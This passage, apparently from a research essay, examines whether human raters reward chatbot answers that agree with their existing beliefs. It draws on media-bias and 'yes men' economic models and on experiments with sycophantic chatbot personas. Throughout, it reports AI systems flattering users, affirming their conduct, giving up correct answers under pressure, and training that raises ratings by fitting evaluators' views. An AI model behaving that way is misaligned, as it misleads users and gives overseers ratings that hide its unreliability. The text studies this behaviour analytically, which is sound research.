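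A rating, like a signature, is a single act at a particular moment, and it can depend on sympathies that the conversation doesn't change. A chatbot can therefore get more signatures by finding the right way to address people who already agree, and a system trained on ratings might raise its score in the same way.

Signing a petition is only partly like rating an answer, though. A signature supports a cause, whereas a rating is supposed to assess an answer, and a company may give its raters detailed instructions for doing so. The chatbot in these experiments also asked for the signature and used techniques such as getting people to make a plan or a series of small commitments, while ordinary answers seldom include a request for a good rating. And signing takes a little effort and gives up a little privacy, so some sympathetic people need a push to do it, while an evaluator has to enter a rating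 anyway. The petition results are therefore a strong reason not to infer people's actions from changes in their attitudes, but only weak evidence about the size of any effect on ratings.

### Reinforcement and conversion

The contrast between mobilizing supporters and converting opponents is much older than AI. Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet repeatedly interviewed voters in Erie County, Ohio, during the 1940 presidential campaign, and published the results in *The People's Choice* (1944). They distinguished three effects of campaign material: reinforcing a choice the voter had already made, activating a leaning the voter had not yet acted on, and converting the voter to the other side. They found that reinforcement was far more common than conversion.

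In *The Effects of Mass Communication* (1960), Joseph Klapper reviewed research on the mass media and concluded that they reinforce existing opinions much more often than they change them. According to Papacharissi's *Uses and Gratifications*, Klapper considered media effects minor but did not dismiss them. He thought they were often indirect and long-term, and depended on both psychological and social factors.

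This pattern arises partly because people choose what to read and listen to, and tend to choose material they already agree with. Experiments on AI persuasion remove this choice by assigning messages at random, which may help explain why they find more conversion than the early election studies did. Human feedback reintroduces the choice in a new form. When evaluators compare two answers and pick the one they agree with more, they are selecting a message, and training then makes similar messages more common.

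Klapper (1963), in *Mass Communication Research*, also complained that the field had concentrated for too long on yes-or-no questions. He welcomed "uses and gratifications" studies of what audiences use the media for and what satisfaction they get from it. A rating is closer to a measure of gratification than of persuasion, because it records how satisfied someone was with an answer, and people can be satisfied by a newspaper or a chatbot that has never changed their minds.

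Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of field experiments supports the older finding that conversion is rare. They estimated an average effect of zero on choices in general elections. They also found that contact long before polling day could shift people's preferences at first, but that these shifts faded before the vote. The analysis is less informative about reinforcement, because a vote records which side someone chose and can't show whether a campaign made its existing supporters surer.

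In *How Gullible Are We?* (2017), the psychologist Hugo Mercier reviewed evidence on propaganda, advertising, political campaigns and religious missions. He concluded that they are generally poor at changing minds, because people check what they hear against what they already believe and what they know of the source. When people do accept a false message, he argued, it is mostly because it fits their existing beliefs, and seldom because they defer too readily to the speaker.

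The AI experiments fit parts of this account better than others. Mercier expects people to respond to arguments, and the most persuasive chatbots were the ones that supplied the most information. But he also expects people to be fairly good at judging what they hear. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied (r = 0.05). People can't check a claim against what they already know if they know nothing about the subject.

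Both sides of the argument about human feedback can use Mercier's account. Hackenburg and colleagues cite his work among theories that suggest hard psychological limits on how far anyone can be persuaded. Defenders of the argument from small persuasion effects can say that such limits would cap what an optimizer could achieve by changing evaluators' beliefs, however capable it became. Critics can reply that an optimizer doesn't have to overcome people's resistance to persuasion if it can find false answers that fit what they already believe.

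Mercier's account supports the critic more strongly when it comes to ratings. It predicts which false answers people will accept, and an optimizer that tries many answers and keeps those with high ratings would tend to find them. Mercier also argues that people are especially reluctant to accept a message when acting on it would have bad consequences for them. That reluctance offers little protection here, because an evaluator who approves a false answer usually suffers none.

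## Why an evaluator whose mind does not change still rewards agreement

Persuasion experiments don't show how much better people rate an answer for agreeing with them, but there are theoretical reasons to expect some effect. Economists worked out most of these reasons before chatbots existed, using models of newspapers whose readers have opinions and of employees whose managers have opinions. Newspaper readers may favour agreement because they enjoy it or because they take it as a sign that the paper is reliable. A manager who gets no pleasure from agreement may still reward it if he can check a report only against his own opinion.

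### Readers who enjoy agreement

Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, asked whether competition makes newspapers accurate. They assume that readers like news that fits their beliefs, and that newspapers can slant a story towards those beliefs by choosing which details to include. A newspaper receives some data, d, and reports n, so its slant is s = n − d. A reader with belief b gets this much satisfaction from the paper:

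satisfaction = ū − χs² − φ(n − b)² − price

Here ū is the value of reading any news at all, χ measures how much the reader dislikes slant, and φ measures how much they dislike news that conflicts with their beliefs. The reader dislikes slant because it takes time and effort to work out the facts behind a slanted story.

If all readers share the belief b, a newspaper with no rivals earns most by satisfying them as much as possible and charging for it. It then reports

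n = [φ/(χ + φ)] × b + [χ/(χ + φ)] × d

which is a weighted average of what readers believe and what the data show. Say readers expect the economy to grow by 3%, the data show 1%, and χ and φ both equal 1. The paper reports 2%. An honest report would cost readers 4 units of satisfaction by conflicting with their beliefs, while the slanted report costs them only 2, one for the slant and one for the conflict that remains. If φ were zero, so that readers wanted only information, the paper would report 1%.

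The reader's belief stays at 3% throughout, so the exploitation term in the earlier formula accounts for all of the slanted report's advantage. The model also contains an agreement premium. Reports of 2% and 0% miss the data by the same amount, but the 2% report differs from the reader's belief by one percentage point and the 0% report by three. Squaring these differences gives 1 and 9, so the reader values the 2% report 8 units more.

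Slant increases with φ and decreases with χ. Only the readers' dislike of slant stops the newspaper from reporting 3%, and an evaluator who can't tell that an answer is slanted has no reason to mark it down. Mullainathan and Shleifer note that the results would be the same if the newspaper bore the cost of slanting instead. RLHF similarly penalises the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour, but this keeps answers close to the earlier ones, which may not be accurate.

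In the model, even a reader whose belief is right on average dislikes news that would change his mind, so the newspaper still slants its reports towards what he expects. Raters with unbiased beliefs could likewise favour answers that leave their views unchanged.

When readers share a belief, competition from a second newspaper drives the price down to zero, but both papers slant as much as the first did alone. When readers disagree with one another, a single paper slants towards their average belief, provided they aren't too far apart. Two competing papers slant towards points 1.5 times as far from that average as the most extreme readers' beliefs, because papers that differ so much have less reason to undercut each other's prices. Someone who reads both papers can recover the facts that each leaves out.

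A newspaper prints the same edition for everyone, but a chatbot can answer each user separately, so it can slant its answers towards each user's own belief instead of the average belief. To cross-check those answers as a reader compares two newspapers, a user would need to see what the chatbot tells people who disagree with them.

The model depends on φ being greater than zero. Mullainathan and Shleifer support this assumption with psychological research finding that people are more likely to seek out, remember and believe information that fits their views. But the findings on belief have another possible explanation, since a reader might mark down a surprising story simply because they doubt it, without finding it unpleasant.

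### Readers who infer reliability from agreement

Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro developed this second explanation in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2006). In their model, readers want only the truth about which of two states the world is in, and they consider one state more likely. High-quality news outlets observe the state perfectly and report it, while ordinary outlets receive an imperfect signal and can misreport that signal. Readers don't know which kind of outlet they are reading.

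A high-quality outlet is always right, so readers expect it to report the state they consider more likely. When a report matches their expectation, they sensibly raise their estimate of the outlet's quality. An ordinary outlet that wants a good reputation therefore has a reason to suppress a signal that contradicts its readers' beliefs. Suppressing such signals can leave everyone worse off, including the outlets.

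A simplified version shows how the incentive depends on the evaluator's confidence. An evaluator believes claim A with probability p and asks a source, such as a chatbot, whether A is true. The evaluator thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable, always answering correctly, or unreliable, answering by coin flip.

The probability that the source is reliable and affirms A is p/2, and the probability that it is guessing and affirms A is 1/4. By Bayes' rule, the evaluator's trust in the source after it agrees, meaning the probability that it is reliable, is

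(p/2) / (p/2 + 1/4) = p / (p + 0.5)

When the source disagrees, similar steps give a trust of (1 − p)/(1.5 − p) and a remaining belief in A of p/(3 − 2p). The table shows the results for four evaluators, with gaps calculated before rounding.

| Initial belief in A | Trust after agreement | Trust after disagreement | Trust gap | Belief in A after disagreement | Fall in belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
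| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 25% | 25 points |
| 80% | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 57% | 23 points |
| 95% | 0.66 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 86% | 9 points |
| 99% | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.64 | 97% | 2 points |

An undecided evaluator learns nothing about the source from the answer, because they have no expectation to compare it with. An evaluator who is 99% sure of A concludes that a source denying A is almost certainly guessing. Both are reasoning correctly. In every row, disagreement divides the odds on A by three, from 4 to 1 down to 4 to 3 for the second evaluator and from 99 to 1 down to 33 to 1 for the last, but the same evidence changes a very confident evaluator's belief by fewer percentage points.

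In this model, the firmest evaluators are the hardest to persuade and also reward agreement the most. This relation doesn't hold for evaluators who are close to undecided. Disagreement lowers belief most, by about 27 points, when the evaluator starts at about 63%. Above that level, the fall shrinks steadily while the trust gap keeps growing.

The trust gap counts as an agreement premium because it can arise between evaluators who read the same answer, where the answer's accuracy can't explain it. If a source affirms A, an evaluator who thought A was 80% likely will give the source a trust of 0.62, and one who thought A was 20% likely will give it 0.29. The gap is wider if evaluators rate how likely the answer is to be right instead of how reliable the source is. The evaluator who starts at 80% would give an agreeing answer a 92% chance of being right and a disagreeing one 43%.

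### Whether evaluators allow for tailoring

The example assumes that an unreliable source flips a coin. But a source that wants to seem reliable, and can guess the evaluator's view, would do better to agree. If the evaluator starts 80% sure of their view and knows that unreliable sources always agree, their trust in the source after agreement is only 0.44. Disagreement would then prove that the source is reliable, so an unreliable source would gain by sometimes disagreeing.

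If unreliable sources agree 80% of the time, as often as the evaluator expects reliable sources to agree, trust stays at 0.50 whether a source agrees or disagrees. An evaluator who fully understood the source's strategy would therefore not reward agreement, even though the source would still agree much more than half the time.

Evaluators who don't allow for the possibility that answers are tailored to their beliefs will trust agreement too much. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) argues that a perfectly rational person can make this mistake. If a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's stated hypothesis, a user who assumes the examples are a fair sample of the world will become overconfident, even without wanting the hypothesis confirmed.

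Ratings alone can't show whether people enjoy agreement or infer reliability from it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), users preferred validating chatbots. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users trusted an objective chatbot less than an ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26). Either mechanism could produce both results.

An experimenter could separate inference about a source's reliability from dislike of being contradicted by telling evaluators the right answer before they rate. In the worked example, an evaluator who learned that A was false would know that a source affirming it had been guessing, and would raise their trust in a source denying it to 0.67. Inference would then favor the source that had disagreed with them, whereas someone who dislikes hearing that they are wrong might still prefer the source that agreed.

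Gentzkow and Shapiro predict less bias where readers learn independently what happened, and find that competition between separately owned outlets can reduce it. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers who share a belief get the same slant from two newspapers as from one, because the slant is part of what they want to buy.

### Workers judged against their manager's opinion

The sales manager's analysts, who learned to blame price, are what economists call yes men. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that firms can create yes men even when no one enjoys agreement. This happens when a firm can't measure a worker's output directly and relies on a manager's judgement instead.

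The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* describes the theory's basic model. A manager wants to know some quantity, X. A worker can research it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate becomes. The manager has his own rougher estimate, and no other information about X will ever become available. To reward effort, the manager has to pay the worker based on how close the worker's report is to the manager's estimate.

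This works well as long as the worker doesn't know what the manager thinks. The manager's estimate scatters around the truth, so the worker's best guess at that estimate is also his best guess at the truth. When he can find out the manager's opinion, his best guess at the estimate is no longer his best guess at the truth.

Suppose a sales manager thinks 80% of lost customers left because of price, while an analyst's careful research puts the figure at 30%. If the research deserves four times as much weight as the manager's impression, and there is no other evidence, the best combined estimate is 40%. But the analyst earns most by reporting 80%, and he earns more by putting effort into learning the manager's opinion than into studying the customers.

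Prendergast concludes that a firm faces a trade-off between effort and honesty, and may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers keep their reasons to be honest. The inefficiency arises even when workers are indifferent to risk. He also predicts that firms will centralize decisions more than they would if workers had no desire to conform.

An evaluator with no answer key is in much the same position as this manager. Even if they want only a correct answer, they have to judge an answer they can't check by comparing it with what they already think. Training then rewards a system for predicting the evaluator's opinion, as the pay scheme rewards the analyst for predicting the manager's.

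A post on Overcoming Bias objects that the theory doesn't explain how real managers behave. Under Prendergast's theory, a manager should hide his opinion until the report arrives, but managers surrounded by yes men usually make their opinions clear. The post suggests that these managers want to display dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their subordinates agree with them. Chatbot users often reveal their opinions simply because the opinion is part of the question.

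Other economists have questioned how general the result is. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, argue that a firm can get both effort and truthful reports from workers with a well-designed contract. If they are right, conformity results from the way firms reward workers and is not an inevitable effect of subjective judgement. That is encouraging for anyone designing a way to collect feedback, but it offers little reassurance about an ordinary choice between two answers, because nobody has designed that choice to remove the reward for agreement.

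Rewarding answers for beating other answers may add to the problem. In *Yes Men in Tournaments*, Nyman and Cummins study employees whose rewards depend on how they rank against one another, and find that this competition can lead them to make investment decisions that agree too closely with preconceived notions. RLHF comparisons also rank answers against each other, but the parallel is loose because the employees decide for themselves how much information to collect.

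Incentives can distort advice in other directions too. *On young Turks and yes men* (Häfner and Taylor, 2022) presents a model in which paying an adviser to do research gives her a reason to exaggerate her findings about expensive projects and play down her findings about cheap ones. She misreports the strength of her findings but not their direction. The person paying her therefore does best to ignore extreme recommendations about expensive projects and mild ones about cheap projects. An optimizer might likewise find that some evaluators reward boldness more than agreement.

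### Small persuasion effects with other causes

People can resist an answer for reasons other than confidence in their own view, so the reasoning in the worked example does not hold in reverse. Even if AI systems barely change people's minds, the premium on agreement need not be large.

One reason an evaluator's belief may barely change is that they doubt the source. If an evaluator believes A with 80% probability and thinks there is only a 10% chance that the source is reliable, disagreement lowers their belief by just 3.4 points. Their trust gap is only 0.11, because agreement does little to raise their trust in the source. An evaluator who is just over 98% sure of A and thinks there is a 50% chance that the source is reliable also moves by 3.4 points, but has a trust gap of 0.63. A persuasion experiment would measure the same effect on both evaluators.

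Weak arguments have a similar result. A chatbot that makes a poor case for a policy may persuade nobody, and readers may rate a weak case for their own side just as poorly. Strong trust in the source complicates the relation further. If an evaluator is 80% confident in a claim and thinks the source is 90% likely to be reliable, disagreement lowers their belief in the claim by 63 points, but leaves their trust in the source only 0.15 lower than agreement would. This is largely because a source with a good reputation can contradict people without losing much trust.

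The inverse relation between persuadability and the premium therefore holds only when people differ in confidence but are otherwise alike, including in how they view the source. It doesn't hold for people who reward agreement because they enjoy it. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, φ is a taste that isn't linked to how easily the reader changes his mind, so an easily persuaded person could also like being agreed with.

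The example is also about a factual claim that is either true or false, while most persuasion experiments measure support for policies. Someone can rate their support for a lower voting age at 90 out of 100 without being 90% certain of any fact, so converting an attitude score into the model's p would be guesswork.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) argues that its evidence should ease worries about AI systems that constantly confirm what people think. Reassuring evidence about people's beliefs does not establish whether evaluators reward agreement a little or a lot.

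### Confidence with and without knowledge

Rewarding agreement is sometimes right. When a mathematician marks down an answer because it contradicts a theorem she knows well, the answer is almost certainly wrong. A trust gap does harm only when evaluators are confident and mistaken.

Two hypothetical evaluators each answer 100 questions and feel 95% sure of every answer. The first is right on 95 questions and the second on 70. Their trust gaps are both 0.56, because the gap depends on how sure they feel. A source that knew every answer would lose the first evaluator's trust on 5 questions and the second's on 30. A source that repeated each evaluator's own views would never lose their trust, but it would be wrong on 5 questions with the first and 30 with the second.

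Mistaken evaluators do much less damage when they are unsure. At 55% confidence the trust gap is only 0.05, so an evaluator who leans the wrong way gives little advantage to a source that leans the same way. This is a reason to care whether raters' confidence matches their accuracy, as well as how much they know.

For well-informed evaluators, rewarding agreement mostly rewards accuracy. This defence weakens as AI systems come to know more than the people who rate them. Suppose an evaluator is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, a system is right on 99%, and their mistakes are independent. Over 1,000 questions they will disagree on about 59, and the system will be right on about 50 of those. If the evaluator is confident and marks down answers that contradict their own, most of the answers they mark down will be correct.

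## Experiments that measure approval and belief together

In the economic models, people can reward agreement even when it doesn't change their minds. To test this with chatbots, experimenters have to ask the same participants what they think of both the chatbot and the subject, ideally before and after the conversation. A few research groups have done all or most of this. Their experiments can also show whether agreement strengthens the views it confirms, which most persuasion experiments can't show because the researchers choose the chatbot's conclusion in advance.

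Researchers have compared an agreeing chatbot with a critical one, an ordinary one and no conversation at all, and the results depend heavily on the comparison.

### Lower ratings for a more accurate chatbot

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Wajiha Naveed and Brandon Fain had 200 people in the United States discuss three proposals with a chatbot: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. Participants gave their opinion and their confidence in it on five-point scales before and after each discussion, and then rated the chatbot.

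Each participant talked to GPT-5.4-mini under one of four sets of instructions, which Naveed and Fain call personas. The objective persona had to put accuracy ahead of agreement and point out weak reasoning while staying respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona affirmed the user's view before gently raising any concern, and the hard-sycophantic persona was never to say the user was wrong. The baseline persona had no added instructions.

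Naveed and Fain also tested the personas on ordinary factual questions. All four scored between 53% and 54%, so the instructions barely affected what the model knew. In a separate test, a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, and the personas' final accuracy differed greatly. The table shows those results alongside what happened to participants' opinions in the discussions.

| Persona | Accuracy under pressure | Opinion changed | Opinion moved away from neutral | Confidence fell |
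|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

Participants rated the objective persona lower than the baseline on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust. But they changed their opinions about equally often with every persona (p = 0.671). This looks like the pattern that exploiting existing beliefs would produce, a difference in approval without a difference in persuasion.

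The null result makes very large differences between personas unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a difference of five or ten percentage points. Each persona had roughly 150 of the 597 discussions. If we treat the discussions as independent, the margin of error on the difference between two personas is about plus or minus 11 points, and the study had at least an 80% chance of detecting a true difference only if it was about 16 points or more. The real margin is probably wider, because most participants contributed three discussions.

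The number of people who changed their answer also doesn't show which way they moved. With the baseline persona, three-quarters of the changes took people further from neutral, compared with about half for the objective persona. This is only suggestive, because chance could just about explain it and the measure also counts people who started with no opinion and picked a side. But Naveed and Fain found a clearer difference in the average direction of change. Compared with the baseline, the objective persona moved people 0.36 points towards disagreeing with the proposals. So the persona affected what people ended up thinking, even though it didn't detectably affect how many changed their answer.

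Participants' confidence rose by 0.38 points on average, with no significant difference between personas. Every participant talked to a chatbot, so the rise might have come simply from explaining a view for several turns. Confidence fell more often after discussions with the objective persona than with the baseline, but the overall test across personas narrowly missed significance after Naveed and Fain corrected for the number of outcomes tested (p = 0.056).

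The lower ratings also don't isolate the agreement premium. The objective persona was instructed to skip unnecessary praise and keep its answers brief, so participants may have disliked its manner more than its disagreement, as Naveed and Fain acknowledge. And the proposals have no correct answer, so the experiment could not hold accuracy constant.

A second study, in which 198 other people wrote emails with feedback from a persona, suggests another reason candour might go unrewarded. People who worked with the objective persona added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 9 for the baseline, but an automated grader detected no difference in the quality of the final emails. Naveed and Fain caution that the tasks may have been easy for some participants, which would make a difference in quality harder to detect.

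### Being told you were in the right

Agreement had a larger effect on belief when it concerned the user's own conduct. Myra Cheng and colleagues report in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, 2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. They also ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants, and their 2025 preprint describes two of these experiments in detail.

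In one experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In every dispute used, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI response that either took the poster's side or agreed with the forum. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real dispute from their own lives with GPT-4o over eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues had told the model to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

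The table shows the difference between the two groups. A positive number means a higher score after the agreeing response. All the scales run up to 7.

| Measure | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
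| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.61 |

Approval and conviction rose together here, but Cheng and colleagues measured conviction only after the conversation, so the results don't show how much the agreeing chatbot strengthened it. In the experiment with real disputes, people who had talked to the agreeing chatbot rated their belief that they were in the right at about 5.2 out of 7, compared with about 4.2 for those who had talked to the disagreeing one. If everyone had started at 5.0, the agreeing chatbot raised that rating by only 0.2 and the disagreeing one lowered it by 0.8, which would mean the agreeing chatbot earned its higher approval almost entirely by fitting what people already thought. If everyone had started at 4.4, the agreeing chatbot raised the rating by 0.8 and the disagreeing one lowered it by only 0.2, so the agreeing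 chatbot also made people a good deal surer.

The disagreeing chatbot in that experiment had to find fault with every user, although the disputes were ambiguous and some users were presumably in the right, so it was not an honest adviser either. A fair reply might have earned a better rating, so the agreeing chatbot's 0.46-point lead in quality ratings may overstate what agreement gains over honesty. The imagined disputes offer a fairer comparison, because the disagreeing response matched the forum's verdict, but those participants were judging someone else's behaviour as if it were their own.

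Participants did not seem to notice the slant. They described the agreeing chatbot as "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disagreeing one. The agreeing chatbot was also less likely to mention the other person in the dispute or their point of view. A chatbot can strengthen a belief through such omissions without stating anything false. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* makes a similar argument about the choice of examples.

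Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments on politics with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. They concluded that agreeable chatbots can make people's attitudes more extreme and leave them overconfident. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, people enjoyed the chatbots because of the validation, and Rathje and colleagues warn of AI "echo chambers" because people prefer sycophantic chatbots but don't recognize that they are sycophantic. The work had not yet passed peer review when PsyPost reported it.

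According to John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann's summary in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes, but models explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted those attitudes. This is good evidence that confirmation can strengthen political views, but not that an ordinary chatbot routinely strengthens them.

### Agreement compared with no conversation

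Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment includes the control that the other studies lack. They asked 1,510 Americans to make ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest some money, how much to give to a stranger and how much tax a person owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then made some decisions without help and others after talking for a few minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

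Of the considerations the ordinary chatbot raised, 62% already supported the user's initial leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77%.

Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to the ordinary chatbot brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, compared with having no conversation. After the more agreeable chatbot, the gap was about the same as with no conversation (a difference of 0.03 standard deviations, which chance could easily explain). Of the 249 researchers they asked for predictions, 82% had expected conversation to move the two sides further apart, as it should if agreement strengthens people's leanings.

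Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the ordinary chatbot flattered people but also told them things they had overlooked. In decisions with a correct answer, it reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. Someone who leans one way is more likely to have missed considerations on the other side, so even a few of these can matter more than a larger number of supporting ones.

The more agreeable chatbot appears harmless when compared with silence and less so when compared with the ordinary chatbot, which brought people 0.18 standard deviations closer together than it did. The earlier example of antibiotics has the same structure. (Many of the decisions in this experiment were matters of taste, so a preserved leaning was not always a mistake.)

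The more agreeable chatbot also raised people's certainty that they had chosen well by more than the ordinary chatbot did. It reduced their errors by less, though this difference was not significant in every analysis. People can therefore become surer of a choice without making a more extreme one, and a study that recorded only their choices would not detect this.

These results make it hard to claim that today's chatbots generally push people further in the direction they were already leaning. They are weaker evidence about subjects that involve people's identity. Choosing how to divide a few dollars is unlikely to threaten anyone's self-image, whereas being told that you treated a friend badly might. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that confirmation could have stronger effects on such subjects, and point to the studies of disputes and politics as possible evidence.

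### When extra agreement earns nothing

In two of these experiments, making the chatbot more agreeable did not improve its ratings. Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment rated the more agreeable chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points on a five-point scale for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the same chatbot for a later task. Naveed and Fain found that neither sycophantic persona received significantly better ratings than the baseline. Satisfaction was about 0.17 points lower with the soft-sycophantic persona and 0.12 lower with the hard-sycophantic one, but those differences could be due to chance.

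The experiments found little difference in approval between ordinary chatbots and more agreeable ones, but this doesn't show that people are indifferent to agreement, because the ordinary chatbots were already very agreeable. Naveed and Fain's baseline persona sided with the user's stated view in 72% to 80% of test questions with two possible answers, where a neutral system would score 50%. Conlon and Schwardmann sent their opening messages to 54 other models, and every one gave more considerations for the user's leaning than against it. The large drop in ratings came when Naveed and Fain reduced agreement by switching from the baseline persona to the objective one.

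Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have calibrated their models to the amount of agreement users like best. If so, a little more or less would lower ratings, even if reaching that level had raised them a great deal during earlier training. Naveed and Fain's results may also have been flat because their participants' satisfaction with the baseline averaged 4.41 out of 5, which left little room for improvement. Ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment averaged about 3.5 out of 5, so a ceiling can't explain why extra agreement didn't raise them.

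If people prefer a certain level of agreement, that might stop training from making a chatbot ever more flattering, but the level they prefer could already be harmful. Their ratings also don't track accuracy well. Under pressure, the hard-sycophantic persona gave up almost all of its correct answers, but people who discussed policy with it rated it about as highly as the baseline. They had not seen it fail the factual test, so they weren't knowingly approving of errors. But a developer relying on their ratings would have had almost no sign that the persona was much less reliable than the baseline.

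### Warnings that lower approval

If people reward agreement because they mistake it for a sign of reliability, telling them that a chatbot tends to agree should make them reward it less. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings in a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a dispute from their own life with the agreeing version of GPT-4o from Cheng and colleagues' study. Some saw no label, some saw a banner identifying the chatbot only as an AI, and others saw the warning "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," either alone or with a further sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

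Stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two explicit warnings lowered trust in the chatbot's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. They also lowered its perceived objectivity and trust in its competence by 0.11 each, and made people less inclined to return to it. People still felt just as understood and validated, and the warnings did not significantly reduce their belief that they had been in the right. Ibrahim and colleagues describe this as a gap between how people perceive an AI system and how much it influences them.

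The evidence for that gap is weaker than the title suggests. The estimated reductions in conviction were 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, close to the 0.11 for objectivity, and their confidence intervals extend to about 0.20. Ibrahim and colleagues had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect that would matter, so the experiment can't exclude a meaningful reduction.

The gap looks more convincing when compared with the size of the original effects. A rough conversion from the confidence intervals in Cheng and colleagues' preprint suggests that the agreeing chatbot produced about 0.3 standard deviations more trust and 0.6 more conviction than the disapproving one. By that estimate, the warnings removed between a third and two-thirds of the extra trust, but only about a seventh of the extra conviction.

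Specific information may work better than a general warning. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's persuasion experiment, people who saw the chatbot's actual instructions shifted their attitudes by about half as much as people who saw only an AI label. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a generic warning may fail because users don't think it applies to them. They also suggest that agreement may influence people through the feeling of being understood, which the warnings didn't change. The two experiments differ in so many ways that either explanation could account for the contrast.

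### Whether approval depends on strengthening

Two findings seem to conflict. People can rate one chatbot well above another with no detectable difference in how often their opinions change, yet having a view confirmed often strengthens it. If people gave high ratings because they had become surer of their views, then a limit on how far AI systems can change beliefs would also limit the ratings those systems can earn by agreeing, and the argument from small persuasion effects would regain some of its force.

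The evidence so far suggests that approval doesn't depend much on strengthening people's existing beliefs. In Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, warnings reduced participants' approval of the chatbot but left most of their conviction in place. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the more agreeable chatbot kept people closer to their original leanings and made them more certain, but they liked it slightly less. If strengthening beliefs were the main source of approval, the two should have moved together in both experiments.

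These comparisons use group averages, so they can't show whether the people who became surer also gave the higher ratings. A better test would record each person's belief before the conversation, then their rating, then their belief again. It would also include an honest chatbot that agrees only when the user is right. None of these experiments has all of those features.

Strengthening a belief may matter more for later ratings, if it makes people rate the next honest answer more harshly, as in the earlier example of the business plan. The experiments described here can't test this because they did not follow people into later rounds of rating.

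### Trust in a system that is usually right

Evaluators often have no opinion on a subject for an answer to confirm. They may still believe that the AI system is usually right, and that belief can also make them more likely to approve a wrong answer.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) paid 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to judge 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They then read an answer with reasoning from an early version of GPT-4, which they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and which was right on 75% of the questions. They gave a new estimate, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final estimate.

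On average, participants were more confident in the system's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. Recchia and colleagues saw the same pattern in a second group of participants, who earned a bonus of $15 for each correct judgement. The research helped somewhat, since people leaned towards the system's answer less strongly when it was wrong. But their final accuracy was 73% to 74%, no better than if they had accepted every answer.

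Finding some support for a wrong answer is normal, and it can be reasonable to become more confident in a particular case. Over many wrong answers, though, informative research should reduce confidence if people weigh it correctly. Suppose a check supports the system's answer 80% of the time when the answer is right and 40% of the time when it is wrong. A supportive result should double the odds that the answer is right (80% against 40%), and an unsupportive one should divide them by three (20% against 60%). Researchers often measure confidence by the natural logarithm of the odds, which rises by 0.69 in the first case and falls by 1.10 in the second. For wrong answers the average change is

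0.4 × 0.69 − 0.6 × 1.10 = −0.38

If an evaluator who trusts the system counts the supportive results correctly but dismisses the others as irrelevant, the average change for wrong answers becomes 0.4 × 0.69, or +0.28. The more the evaluator checks, the more confident they become in wrong answers, even though every piece of support they found was real.

Recchia and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, suggesting that participants became more confident whenever they found information supporting any of the system's claims. Misleading sources are another possible explanation, since web searches may also point non-experts to the wrong answers on the questions that GPT-4 got wrong. A group that researched the same questions without seeing the system's answers could help separate the two explanations. Recchia and colleagues recruited such a group, which scored 73% overall, but with ten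 members it was too small to settle the matter. Its two best members scored about 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the system's answers.

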